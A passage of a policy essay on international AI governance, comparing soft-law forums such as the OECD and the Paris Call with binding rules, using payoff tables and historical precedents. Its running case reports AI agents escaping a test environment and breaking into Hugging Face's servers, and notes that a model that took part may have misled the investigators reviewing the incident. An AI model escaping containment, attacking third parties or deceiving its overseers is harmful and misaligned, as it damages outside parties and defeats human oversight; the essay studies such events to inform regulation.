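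Neither database could have given a warning, because only people at OpenAI had seen the signs in May, and they had no duty to tell anyone outside the company. Under the OECD's definitions, agents reaching the internet from a closed test would probably have counted as a hazard. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) provides 29 criteria for describing such events, but it doesn't require anyone to report them. A compulsory report in late May would have reached a regulator about six weeks before the attack. That might not have been enough, since OpenAI had the same information and misjudged it, but the regulator could have asked why testing was continuing.

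Binding law did little better before the attack. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. If he is right, a criminal case would be harder wherever the law requires intent. The Next Web reports that Europe's rules on reporting incidents may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. A binding rule can also miss a frontier risk if legislators write it for products on the market.

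### Why some agreements need enforcement

Simple games from economics help explain why voluntary standards succeed in some areas and not others. The payoffs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose two governments are each choosing a definition of an AI system, A or B. Companies can trade more easily if the definitions match, so each government gets a payoff of 3 if they match and 0 if they don't. The first number in each cell is the first government's payoff.

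| | Second government chooses A | Second government chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First government chooses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First government chooses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both have chosen A, either would lose 3 by switching alone, so the agreement holds without inspectors or fines. The governments only need a way to settle on one option, which the OECD is good at providing. This is probably one reason its definition spread so widely while its vaguer advice on safety had less visible effect. But both governments can also get stuck with a poor definition, because neither wants to be the first to change it.

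Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a powerful model until they have checked its safeguards. If both delay, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one delays, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. If neither delays, each gets 1.

| | Second developer holds back | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First developer races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

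Both developers would rather both hold back than both race. But each gains 1 by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. A promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so in a single round both developers race.

A penalty for racing can change the result. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects racing, and *F* the penalty, in the same units as the payoffs. A developer that races then expects to lose *p* × *F* in penalties.

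- If the rival holds back, restraint pays 3 and racing pays 4 − *pF*. Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − *pF*, which means *pF* ≥ 1.
- If the rival races, restraint pays 0 and racing pays 1 − *pF*. Restraint is at least as good when 0 ≥ 1 − *pF*, which again means *pF* ≥ 1.

Restraint therefore holds in a single round only if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 2. With a 10% chance, it has to be at least 10, which is more than any developer could gain in the game. If nobody can detect racing, no penalty is large enough.

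The Hiroshima reporting framework is weak at both detecting and penalising violations. The OECD does not look for violations, and the most it can do about one is remove the company's name and logo from a website. Bad publicity can also hurt the company, but only if journalists or competitors find out about the violation.

There are two good objections to this model. One is that developers meet more than once. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A developer that races first gains an extra 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). They equal or exceed the gain of 1 when *d* is at least one third, so even fairly impatient developers could sustain restraint without a regulator.

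That result requires each developer to see what its rival did, which is difficult when the rival uses a model only internally. It also requires later rounds, because the threat of retaliation may not matter if one round of racing could bring a permanent lead or an irreversible disaster.

The other objection is that racing is dangerous for the racers too. Suppose that any racing, by one developer or both, lowers each developer's expected payoff by 1.5 because of the risk of disaster. A developer with a restrained rival then gets 3 by holding back and only 2.5 by racing, so mutual restraint can sustain itself. But if the rival races, holding back yields −1.5 and racing yields −0.5, so each still needs to trust the other. Good evidence about the danger can therefore partly substitute for a penalty. This is the best argument for using expert reports and international discussion to reduce frontier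 risks, though it works only if the people running the companies believe the evidence.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was deliberately racing in the Hugging Face case. It had tried to isolate its agents and repaired faults when it found them, but it also resumed testing within days of a security incident it had not fully understood. One would expect that from a company in a hurry, but OpenAI's published account does not establish that competition was the reason. Penalties would give a company in such a case a reason to look longer for problems before it resumes testing.

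### The functions that frontier risks require

To make restraint worthwhile for frontier developers, one or more public authorities would have to perform these functions:

- **Inspection:** find out what a developer is building and whether its safeguards work.
- **Thresholds:** decide which capabilities trigger extra precautions or a halt.
- **Penalties:** make breaking the rules cost more than it gains, and order a developer to stop where necessary.
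- **Speed:** make sure someone can act before the harm spreads.
- **Membership:** apply the rules to every developer whose racing would undermine the others' restraint.

The three forums can contribute to some of these requirements, but none of them can compel a developer to do anything. The OECD can propose a common format for incident reports, and the World Economic Forum's playbook describes tests that an inspector might use.

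### Inspection

The METR and Redwood investigation shows how much outsiders can learn with a company's cooperation. OpenAI gave the three investigators six days on its premises, over a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, and conversations with nine researchers. METR took no payment for the assessment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

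OpenAI also controlled much of what Wijk and colleagues could examine and publish. It defined the dates and agreed seven questions with them, including one it had added. The effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and its plans to prevent another one were all out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they noted, such as some details of how the main model was trained and used, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about their findings on the agents' behaviour, but it leaves open whether OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

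The investigators could not read so much material themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. A public inspectorate would face the same problem, so it would need its own trusted analysis tools as well as the legal right to enter.

Companies have begun to allow more regular inspection. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilot includes rules on disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. This is an improvement on a questionnaire, but it is voluntary, so it reaches only developers willing to let inspectors in, and those are probably not the ones that most need inspecting. According to The Decoder, METR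 had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such events systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

### Thresholds and penalties

OpenAI already uses capability thresholds. According to its 2025 report to the OECD, a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before the company develops it further. On that description, a "High" rating would have imposed no requirements on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, yet such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A public threshold would therefore have to cover what a company does with a model internally.

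Thresholds also depend on tests, and the tests can be dangerous. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test meant to measure hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. An authority that required developers to measure dangerous abilities would therefore also have to set conditions for the test environment, or it might cause the kind of accident it was trying to prevent.

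A developer can make substantial changes without being fined, perhaps because of publicity alone. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some training of its most advanced models, tightened internet access and put much more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning. But by then its agents had attacked another company, which had announced the break-in publicly. OpenAI made no comparable response to the signs in May, which involved no harm to anyone outside the company. Penalties, such as a fine for failing to report that agents had escaped a test environment, are most useful for near misses.

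### Speed

The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers less than three days after their first message on the new board. No international body could have met in that time, let alone agreed on what to do. A national regulator with full legal powers would probably have been too slow as well, because even OpenAI did not know about it.

A fast response therefore has to come mainly from automatic controls on the developer's own systems. OpenAI reached the same conclusion and wrote that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". A public authority can check beforehand that these controls exist, and require a developer to tell other companies at once when something escapes. For five days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, there was no public explanation of who had done it. An emergency contact point, with a duty to use it, could have helped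 once OpenAI knew, but it would not have made up for the lack of detection before then.

The forums work far too slowly to set conditions on a test that starts next week. The OECD took five years to make its first broad revision of the Principles, and companies normally report under the Hiroshima framework once a year. Those intervals are reasonable for comparing policies.

### Membership

China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, and its developers cannot take part in the Hiroshima reporting framework. This matters because Chinese models are not far behind the leading ones. In December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights was Chinese, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put it about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months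 behind in cybersecurity. Developers' unreleased models are further ahead, but OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities that made the Hugging Face attack possible.

The second game shows why this weakens a rule that binds only one side. Suppose an American developer faces an expected penalty of more than 1 and holds back, while a Chinese rival faces none and races. The American developer gets 0 and the rival gets 4. American politicians would face pressure to drop the penalty, and other developers would have little reason to support it.

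The same argument applies within the OECD's membership. Meta, xAI and Mistral could have reported under the Hiroshima framework, but none did. A rule requiring every eligible company to report would close that gap without any agreement with China.

A lead of a few months can still be valuable, because software companies could use it to repair the weaknesses that a new model finds before others have a model that can exploit them. So restraint by one country's developers can help, but only for a limited time. Once someone has published the weights of a capable model, controls on closed models do not stop people from using the open one.

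*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji) points out that the OECD's and GPAI's principles are spreading without most countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean having taken part. Few of these poorer countries are home to a frontier developer, so their absence hardly affects the race to build frontier AI. But a cyberattack or an engineered disease could reach them as easily as anyone else, and a global rule needs their support to be legitimate. They may also want such a rule to address other problems. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists environmental damage, unemployment, unequal access to AI and the loss of indigenous knowledge among its main concerns. Governments that want these countries to endorse rules on frontier AI will probably have to offer something on those subjects too.

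### Proposals for new institutions

Researchers have proposed many bodies to fill these gaps. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models. The right-hand column below applies each model to a case like Hugging Face.

| Model | Main task | Possible use in such a case |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establish what researchers know | Explain how agents come to behave this way |
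| Political consensus and norms | Help governments agree on a response | Agree that developers should report near misses |
| Coordination of regulation | Align national rules | Set one reporting form and deadline |
| Enforcement | Uphold standards or restrictions | Inspect test environments and order a halt |
| Emergency response | Stabilise a crisis | Warn other platforms and coordinate the defence |
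| Joint research | Pool scientific work across countries | Develop safer ways to test models |
| Sharing benefits or access | Spread the gains from AI | Little, except as a reason for more countries to join |

The review places the OECD, the G7 and the G20 in the second group. It argues that such clubs can move faster than larger bodies because their members already agree on much, and that they can make it easier to create stricter institutions later.

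Several of the proposals would provide better information. According to the review, Ho and colleagues want a Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on the risks of advanced systems and how to manage them. Mulgan and colleagues propose a Global AI Observatory with a standard database of incidents, a register of the most important AI systems and an annual report, along with model laws for governments to adapt. An authority could have learned from a register that OpenAI's research model existed, but neither the commission nor the observatory would have had the power to stop the tests.

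Proposals for a stronger body usually draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. An equivalent for AI could share useful systems with countries that accept inspection. This would give governments that are not competing to build frontier AI a reason to join, but it would also spread capable systems more widely.

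Developers have also made proposals. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards for frontier AI, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. It also called for the United States to lead. A company has an interest in shaping the rules it will have to follow, but the second game also suggests a more respectable motive, since a developer that would like to be careful is better off if its rivals have to be careful too.

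### Would a binding body do any better?

Sceptics reply that legal powers would not enable a body to see what developers are doing. Nuclear inspectors look for physical material that is hard to make and can be measured, whereas a model is a file that can be copied and its abilities are hard to judge even with full access. Three specialists needed six days, a company's cooperation and over a million message-board entries to understand one week of one incident. An international inspector might have to do similar work in a country whose government regards the inspection as spying.

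Large data centres and advanced chips are easier to find and count than software, so an agreement could start with them. Inspectors could then detect a new training project on the largest scale more easily than the misuse of an existing model. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, not a training run, and an inspector counting chips would probably not have noticed it.

The other difficulty is that states must consent to being inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons, but not the five it recognises as nuclear powers, to accept IAEA inspections. With AI, the United States and China would be the most important countries to inspect and the best able to refuse. *International AI Institutions* warns that proposals modelled on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much world politics has changed. American governments have increasingly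 preferred non-binding agreements to treaties, and states tend to extend existing bodies instead of creating new ones.

These objections are serious for a world regulator with broad powers but weaker for narrower rules. Without a treaty, a government can make its own developers report escapes from test environments or admit inspectors chosen by a regulator, and the United States alone could apply such rules to the companies behind most of the known incidents. Verification does not have to be perfect either. In the second game, catching one violation in four is enough if the penalty is at least 4.

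However, no court could impose such a penalty on the United States or China against its will. The most likely punishment for racing would be that the other side starts racing too, which deters a government only if it expects to be found out in time.

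## Can soft law become binding quickly enough?

Soft law can become binding in under two years when a legislature is ready to enact it, as California did with developers' safety frameworks in 2025. Agreement between countries usually takes longer. The OECD went from a recommendation on bribery to a signed treaty in less than four years, but fifteen years passed between its privacy guidelines and the European Union's first binding privacy directive. At the present pace of AI development, even the bribery treaty's timeline may be too slow for frontier risks.

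### The case for soft law

Supporters of soft law first point out that binding law is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The OECD developed its Principles in about a year.

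Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that traditional regulation of AI would at best be sporadic and piecemeal for some years, and that soft law would fill most of the gap. Soft law is also easier to correct, which matters because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best on AI agents. A committee can revise a guideline without waiting for a parliament to amend a statute.

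Soft law can also bring in governments that would refuse a treaty. China accepted the G20's version of the Principles, and the United States still adheres to the OECD Recommendation although its government dislikes most international work on AI. Taking part may make stricter rules easier to accept later, because officials have agreed on terms and companies have already paid for the record-keeping. Legislators can then reuse parts of a voluntary text in a statute, as the EU did when it put the OECD's definition of an AI system into the AI Act.

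For this argument to work, voluntary rules need to lead to earlier or better binding rules, but they do not need to stop a determined developer. Governments have tried this approach in other fields.

### Three precedents

| | Privacy | Foreign bribery | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First non-binding text | OECD guidelines, September 1980 | OECD Recommendation, May 1994 | 40 recommendations, April 1990 |
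| Step that gave it force | EU directive, October 1995 | Treaty signed in December 1997, in force from February 1999 | First public list of uncooperative countries, June 2000 |
| Time between them | 15 years | 3 years and 7 months to signature | 10 years |
| Main pressure on reluctant governments | Fear of losing data transfers from Europe | American trade interests, then peer review | Banks' wariness of listed countries |

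The OECD's privacy guidelines contained eight principles, including that organisations should collect personal data fairly, use it only for stated purposes and let people see the data held about them. Several European countries already had privacy laws, and governments feared that conflicting rules would interrupt the flow of data and harm trade. The guidelines gave other countries a model, and Australia's parliament referred to them in its Privacy Act of 1988.

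The binding international rules came from other organisations. The Council of Europe opened its privacy treaty, Convention 108, for signature in January 1981, four months after the OECD acted, so the two organisations must have worked in parallel. The EU followed with its 1995 directive and then the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) presents the texts in this order, but the order does not show that each caused the next.

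The directive spread beyond Europe because it restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which gave those countries' governments a commercial reason to pass similar laws. The United States accepted the OECD guidelines in 1980 and still has no general federal privacy statute. A government can accept voluntary guidelines and go decades without making them binding if nothing pushes it to do so.

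**Foreign bribery** is the best precedent for speed. The United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, and the companies complained that European competitors could still do so and, in some countries, deduct the bribes from their taxes. American governments therefore wanted other exporting countries to accept the same rule. In its 1994 Recommendation, the OECD Council asked members to take effective measures against foreign bribery, and a working group followed up. The Council addressed the tax deductions in 1996. In May 1997 it asked governments to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of the year and to put bills before their legislatures by April 1998. They signed the treaty in December 1997.

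Because governments were reluctant to go first, the negotiators also agreed that the treaty would take effect only once five of the ten largest exporting countries, with at least 60% of those ten countries' exports, had ratified it. An AI treaty could similarly take effect once the countries with most of the world's advanced computing capacity had joined. This would be harder for AI because China is not an OECD member, whereas most of the large exporters of the 1990s were.

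Peer review has since kept up some pressure. Examiners from two other countries study a government's laws, visit the country and question prosecutors and companies. The working group then adopts a report, which the government under review cannot veto. In December 2006 the United Kingdom dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems' dealings with Saudi Arabia. The group publicly criticised Britain's outdated bribery law, and Parliament passed a new one in 2010, eleven years after the treaty took effect, though domestic critics had also wanted one. Prosecutions remain rare in many member countries, and in February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new investigations under the American law that had started the process.

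The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, shows that non-binding standards can have a large effect without a treaty. The G7 created it in July 1989, and it issued 40 recommendations nine months later. Its secretariat is at the OECD in Paris, but FATF is a separate body. Governments assess each other's laws and check whether they work in practice.

In June 2000 FATF published a list of 15 countries and territories it considered uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands. It eventually listed 23 and removed each after it changed its laws or procedures. The last, Myanmar, came off the list in October 2006. FATF now keeps one list of countries under increased monitoring and a shorter one of high-risk countries. No court can enforce the recommendations, but banks treat business with a listed country as riskier and may refuse it. Listing works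 because nearly every country needs access to the main financial centres, which FATF's members control.

FATF's list works much less well against those members. Evaluators criticised the United States in 2006 and 2016 for letting people hide who owned a company, but FATF never listed the country. A similar list for AI would probably have the same weakness, since the countries with the leading developers would be the hardest to list. It could still affect individual companies, because developers need chips, cloud computing, insurance and large customers. At present the OECD publishes the names of organisations that report under the Hiroshima framework, but not of those that decline.

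### Do companies keep voluntary AI commitments?

Most voluntary AI programmes have no such pressure behind them. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that only about 30% publicly mentioned any means of implementation or enforcement. Even that share overstates enforcement, because an internal committee or a staff training course could count.

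*Soft law 2.0*, an article written for the OECD about the same survey, classifies about 79% of the programmes as principles, recommendations or strategies. Only 16 were certification or voluntary programmes, and 12 were voluntary moratoriums or bans. The survey covered what the programmes contained but not whether anyone followed them, and it ended before frontier developers made their main commitments to governments.

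Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same database. Soft law works better when people consider it legitimate and when there is credible indirect enforcement, as with FATF's lists. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard, or a funder might withhold a grant.

Two later sets of promises are more relevant to frontier AI. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing, protection of model weights and sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator.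 They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%. Companies did well where they had their own reasons to act. For example, all 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to fit its count of zeros.) Some high scores mean little. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce them.

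A company can score low without having broken its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and describing security in detail may weaken it. A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed anything, since the company might have acted the same way without it. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments, so there is little evidence on whether companies kept their promises or acted differently because of them.

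At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

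The published frameworks were mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group SaferAI, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so each could still largely decide for itself when it had reached its limit. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

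These scores reflect SaferAI's demanding criteria and rate companies' documents rather than their conduct. But a company that copied the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so much of the weakness comes from what companies chose to promise rather than from gaps in technical knowledge.

Outside scrutiny can show how much depends on a company's own judgement. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR access to non-public evidence behind part of its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

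### Routes to binding rules for AI

Statutes have already begun to make the Seoul promises binding. Developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models by signing an EU code of practice, whose signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

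California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit. The summit was only one of the causes. State legislators had passed a more demanding bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and some developers had frameworks before Seoul. Still, lawmakers could write a short requirement to publish and follow a framework because the companies had already shown they could produce one.

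The weakness of this method is that the law is as vague as the documents it relies on. A developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise less. A million-dollar fine is also small compared with what a frontier developer might gain by releasing a model first.

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct gained a monitoring mechanism in 16 months. According to Brookings, the G7 committed in the Trento Declaration of March 2024 to developing monitoring mechanisms, and the OECD's questionnaire followed.

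In June 2026 the French safety organisation CeSIA compared the new version of that questionnaire with the EU's rules. According to the comparison, which the OECD published, 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and 58% of those show strong or partial alignment with them. That is about 46% of the whole questionnaire.

The overlap mainly helps companies that have already prepared evidence for the AI Act, so in the EU the voluntary scheme follows the law. Elsewhere, the scheme might come before the law. A government without an AI law, such as Canada's, could make the questionnaire compulsory, and many companies would already know how to fill it in. The government would have to add questions about incidents and a way to check the answers.

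**Procurement.** Governments can also attach conditions to their own spending, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls the "power of the purse". A ministry buying AI agents could refuse bids from developers that have not filed a Hiroshima report, or ask for an auditor's confirmation of the answers on security. This may not need a new statute, and a company that wants the contract has a clear reason to comply.

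*HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (Goldman, 2026) presents the software company Salesforce's case for reporting. The advantage will be small unless buyers ask to see the reports. Procurement also reaches only developers that want to sell to the government, and an ordinary contract would not cover tests of a model the developer never intends to sell.

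**Complaints.** The OECD's due diligence guidance for AI, on finding and addressing harm connected to a company's business, is linked to something the Principles lack, a place to complain. The guidance applies the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which date from 1976 and cover every industry. Those Guidelines do not bind companies. But a legally binding OECD Council Decision obliges the more than 50 governments that follow them to set up a National Contact Point. A complaint goes through these steps:

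1. A person, trade union or other organisation tells the contact point that a company has not followed the Guidelines.
2. The contact point decides whether the complaint deserves further examination.
3. If it does, the contact point offers mediation, which the company can refuse.
4. The contact point publishes a statement on the outcome, usually with recommendations. Some contact points also state whether the company broke the Guidelines.

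Job applicants rejected by biased software could use this procedure, as could a company whose servers another developer's AI agents had broken into. The procedure often takes more than a year, and the contact point cannot inspect a laboratory or impose a fine. A government can add its own consequences, as Canada did in 2015 when it withdrew trade support abroad from the mining company China Gold, which had not responded to an offer of dialogue about a mine in Tibet.

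Legislators have turned OECD due diligence guidance into law before. The OECD published guidance on minerals from conflict areas in 2011. American regulators relied on it in a disclosure rule the next year, and an EU regulation made similar checks compulsory for larger importers from January 2021. If legislators did the same with the AI guidance, OECD Watch's complaint that it leaves out many risks would matter much more.

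### The pace of AI development

Five years passed between the OECD Principles and their main revision. AI now appears to be improving considerably faster than it did then, at least at one leading developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this apparent acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing over 11 weeks, and interviewed about 15 employees.

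METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

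A simple calculation shows what these figures would mean for a text that governments revise every five years.

| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Time needed for what was then five years' progress |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 4.5 years |
| 1.4 times | 3.6 years |
| 2 times | 2.5 years |
| 2.9 times | 1.7 years |

The comparison is rough because METR did not measure progress between 2019 and 2024. But on METR's central estimate, AI could progress as much as it would have in nearly five years at the earlier pace before the next report on the Principles, which is due by May 2029. If governments started work on an AI treaty now and moved as fast as they did on bribery, they would sign it after about seven years' worth of progress at that earlier pace. Progress may also speed up further, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

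Some rules stay useful longer than others. A duty to notify a regulator within a day if an agent escapes from a test environment would make as much sense for a model built in 2029 as for one built in 2026, but a threshold based on a benchmark score could be out of date within months. Legislators can therefore put the lasting duties into a statute and leave the thresholds to a regulator or standards body that can change them quickly.

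### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies. The Call remained open for endorsements, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, no longer including the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

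Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, as did Mistral, which had not filed a Hiroshima report by late November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

The Paris Call's wording on shutdown is clearly better than the OECD's. Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" with which they can stop the models they control, and the commitment also covers training and internal use. The OECD's clause on overriding AI systems mentions neither. The Paris wording would have covered OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's problem there was a lack of detection, and the developers only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring.

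Other passages are weaker still. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories see value in sharing information about serious incidents and will explore whether a mechanism for this would help. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

Its most useful sentence for future law may be the promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This means little in a country without such standards, but once a government proposes some, companies that have signed will find it awkward to oppose them. The British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which includes the United States and China, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

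Two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a more ambitious step at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He urged countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the makers of AI should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

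A year is long enough to agree a non-binding text, as the OECD and FATF have shown, but almost certainly too short for a treaty with inspectors. The negotiators of the bribery treaty took more than three years to get from an agreed recommendation to signing, even though they did not have to give foreigners access to secret technology.

The UN has two advantages over the OECD. China is a member, and the Security Council can bind every country without waiting for ratification. In September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council obliged all states to make financing terrorism a crime. It could act as quickly on AI after a disaster, or before one if its permanent members were frightened enough. However, Guterres can only request action, and either the United States or China could veto it.

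### Can voluntary schemes delay binding rules?

Critics argue that voluntary schemes postpone the laws they are supposed to lead to. A minister who can point to signed promises has less reason to spend time on a bill, and a company may make promises to discourage one. *Soft law 2.0*, which favours soft law, counts the wish to avoid stricter rules among the main reasons for joining a voluntary scheme. Its example is the age-rating system that video game publishers created to keep the government out of their industry.

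Voluntary commitments can weaken before they become binding. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates those of frontier developers as failing four of its six governance tests and strained on the other two. Developers revise their commitments on their own, no forum makes them justify their decisions, and when one weakens its standards, its rivals have a reason to follow.

American policy since 2023 fits this account. The companies that made commitments to the White House that year said they would follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. Three years later, in September 2026, President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed a new agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

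Defenders of soft law can reply that politicians made that choice and voluntary schemes did not cause it. The Trump administration objected to burdensome regulation in general, so it would probably have opposed a binding law even if nobody had signed anything in 2023. Legislators in the EU and California passed laws even though voluntary frameworks already existed. Nobody can observe the same country without its voluntary scheme, so the evidence cannot establish how much delay such schemes cause. The reply is fairly convincing for the United States since 2025, but less so for governments that say they want binding rules and keep signing declarations.

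Governments could reduce the risk of delay by giving each voluntary scheme an end date, as the OECD Council did when it set the 1997 deadlines for a bribery treaty and national laws. The countries that signed the Paris Call could announce that in a year they will make independent evaluation compulsory for any frontier developer that has not accepted it by then.
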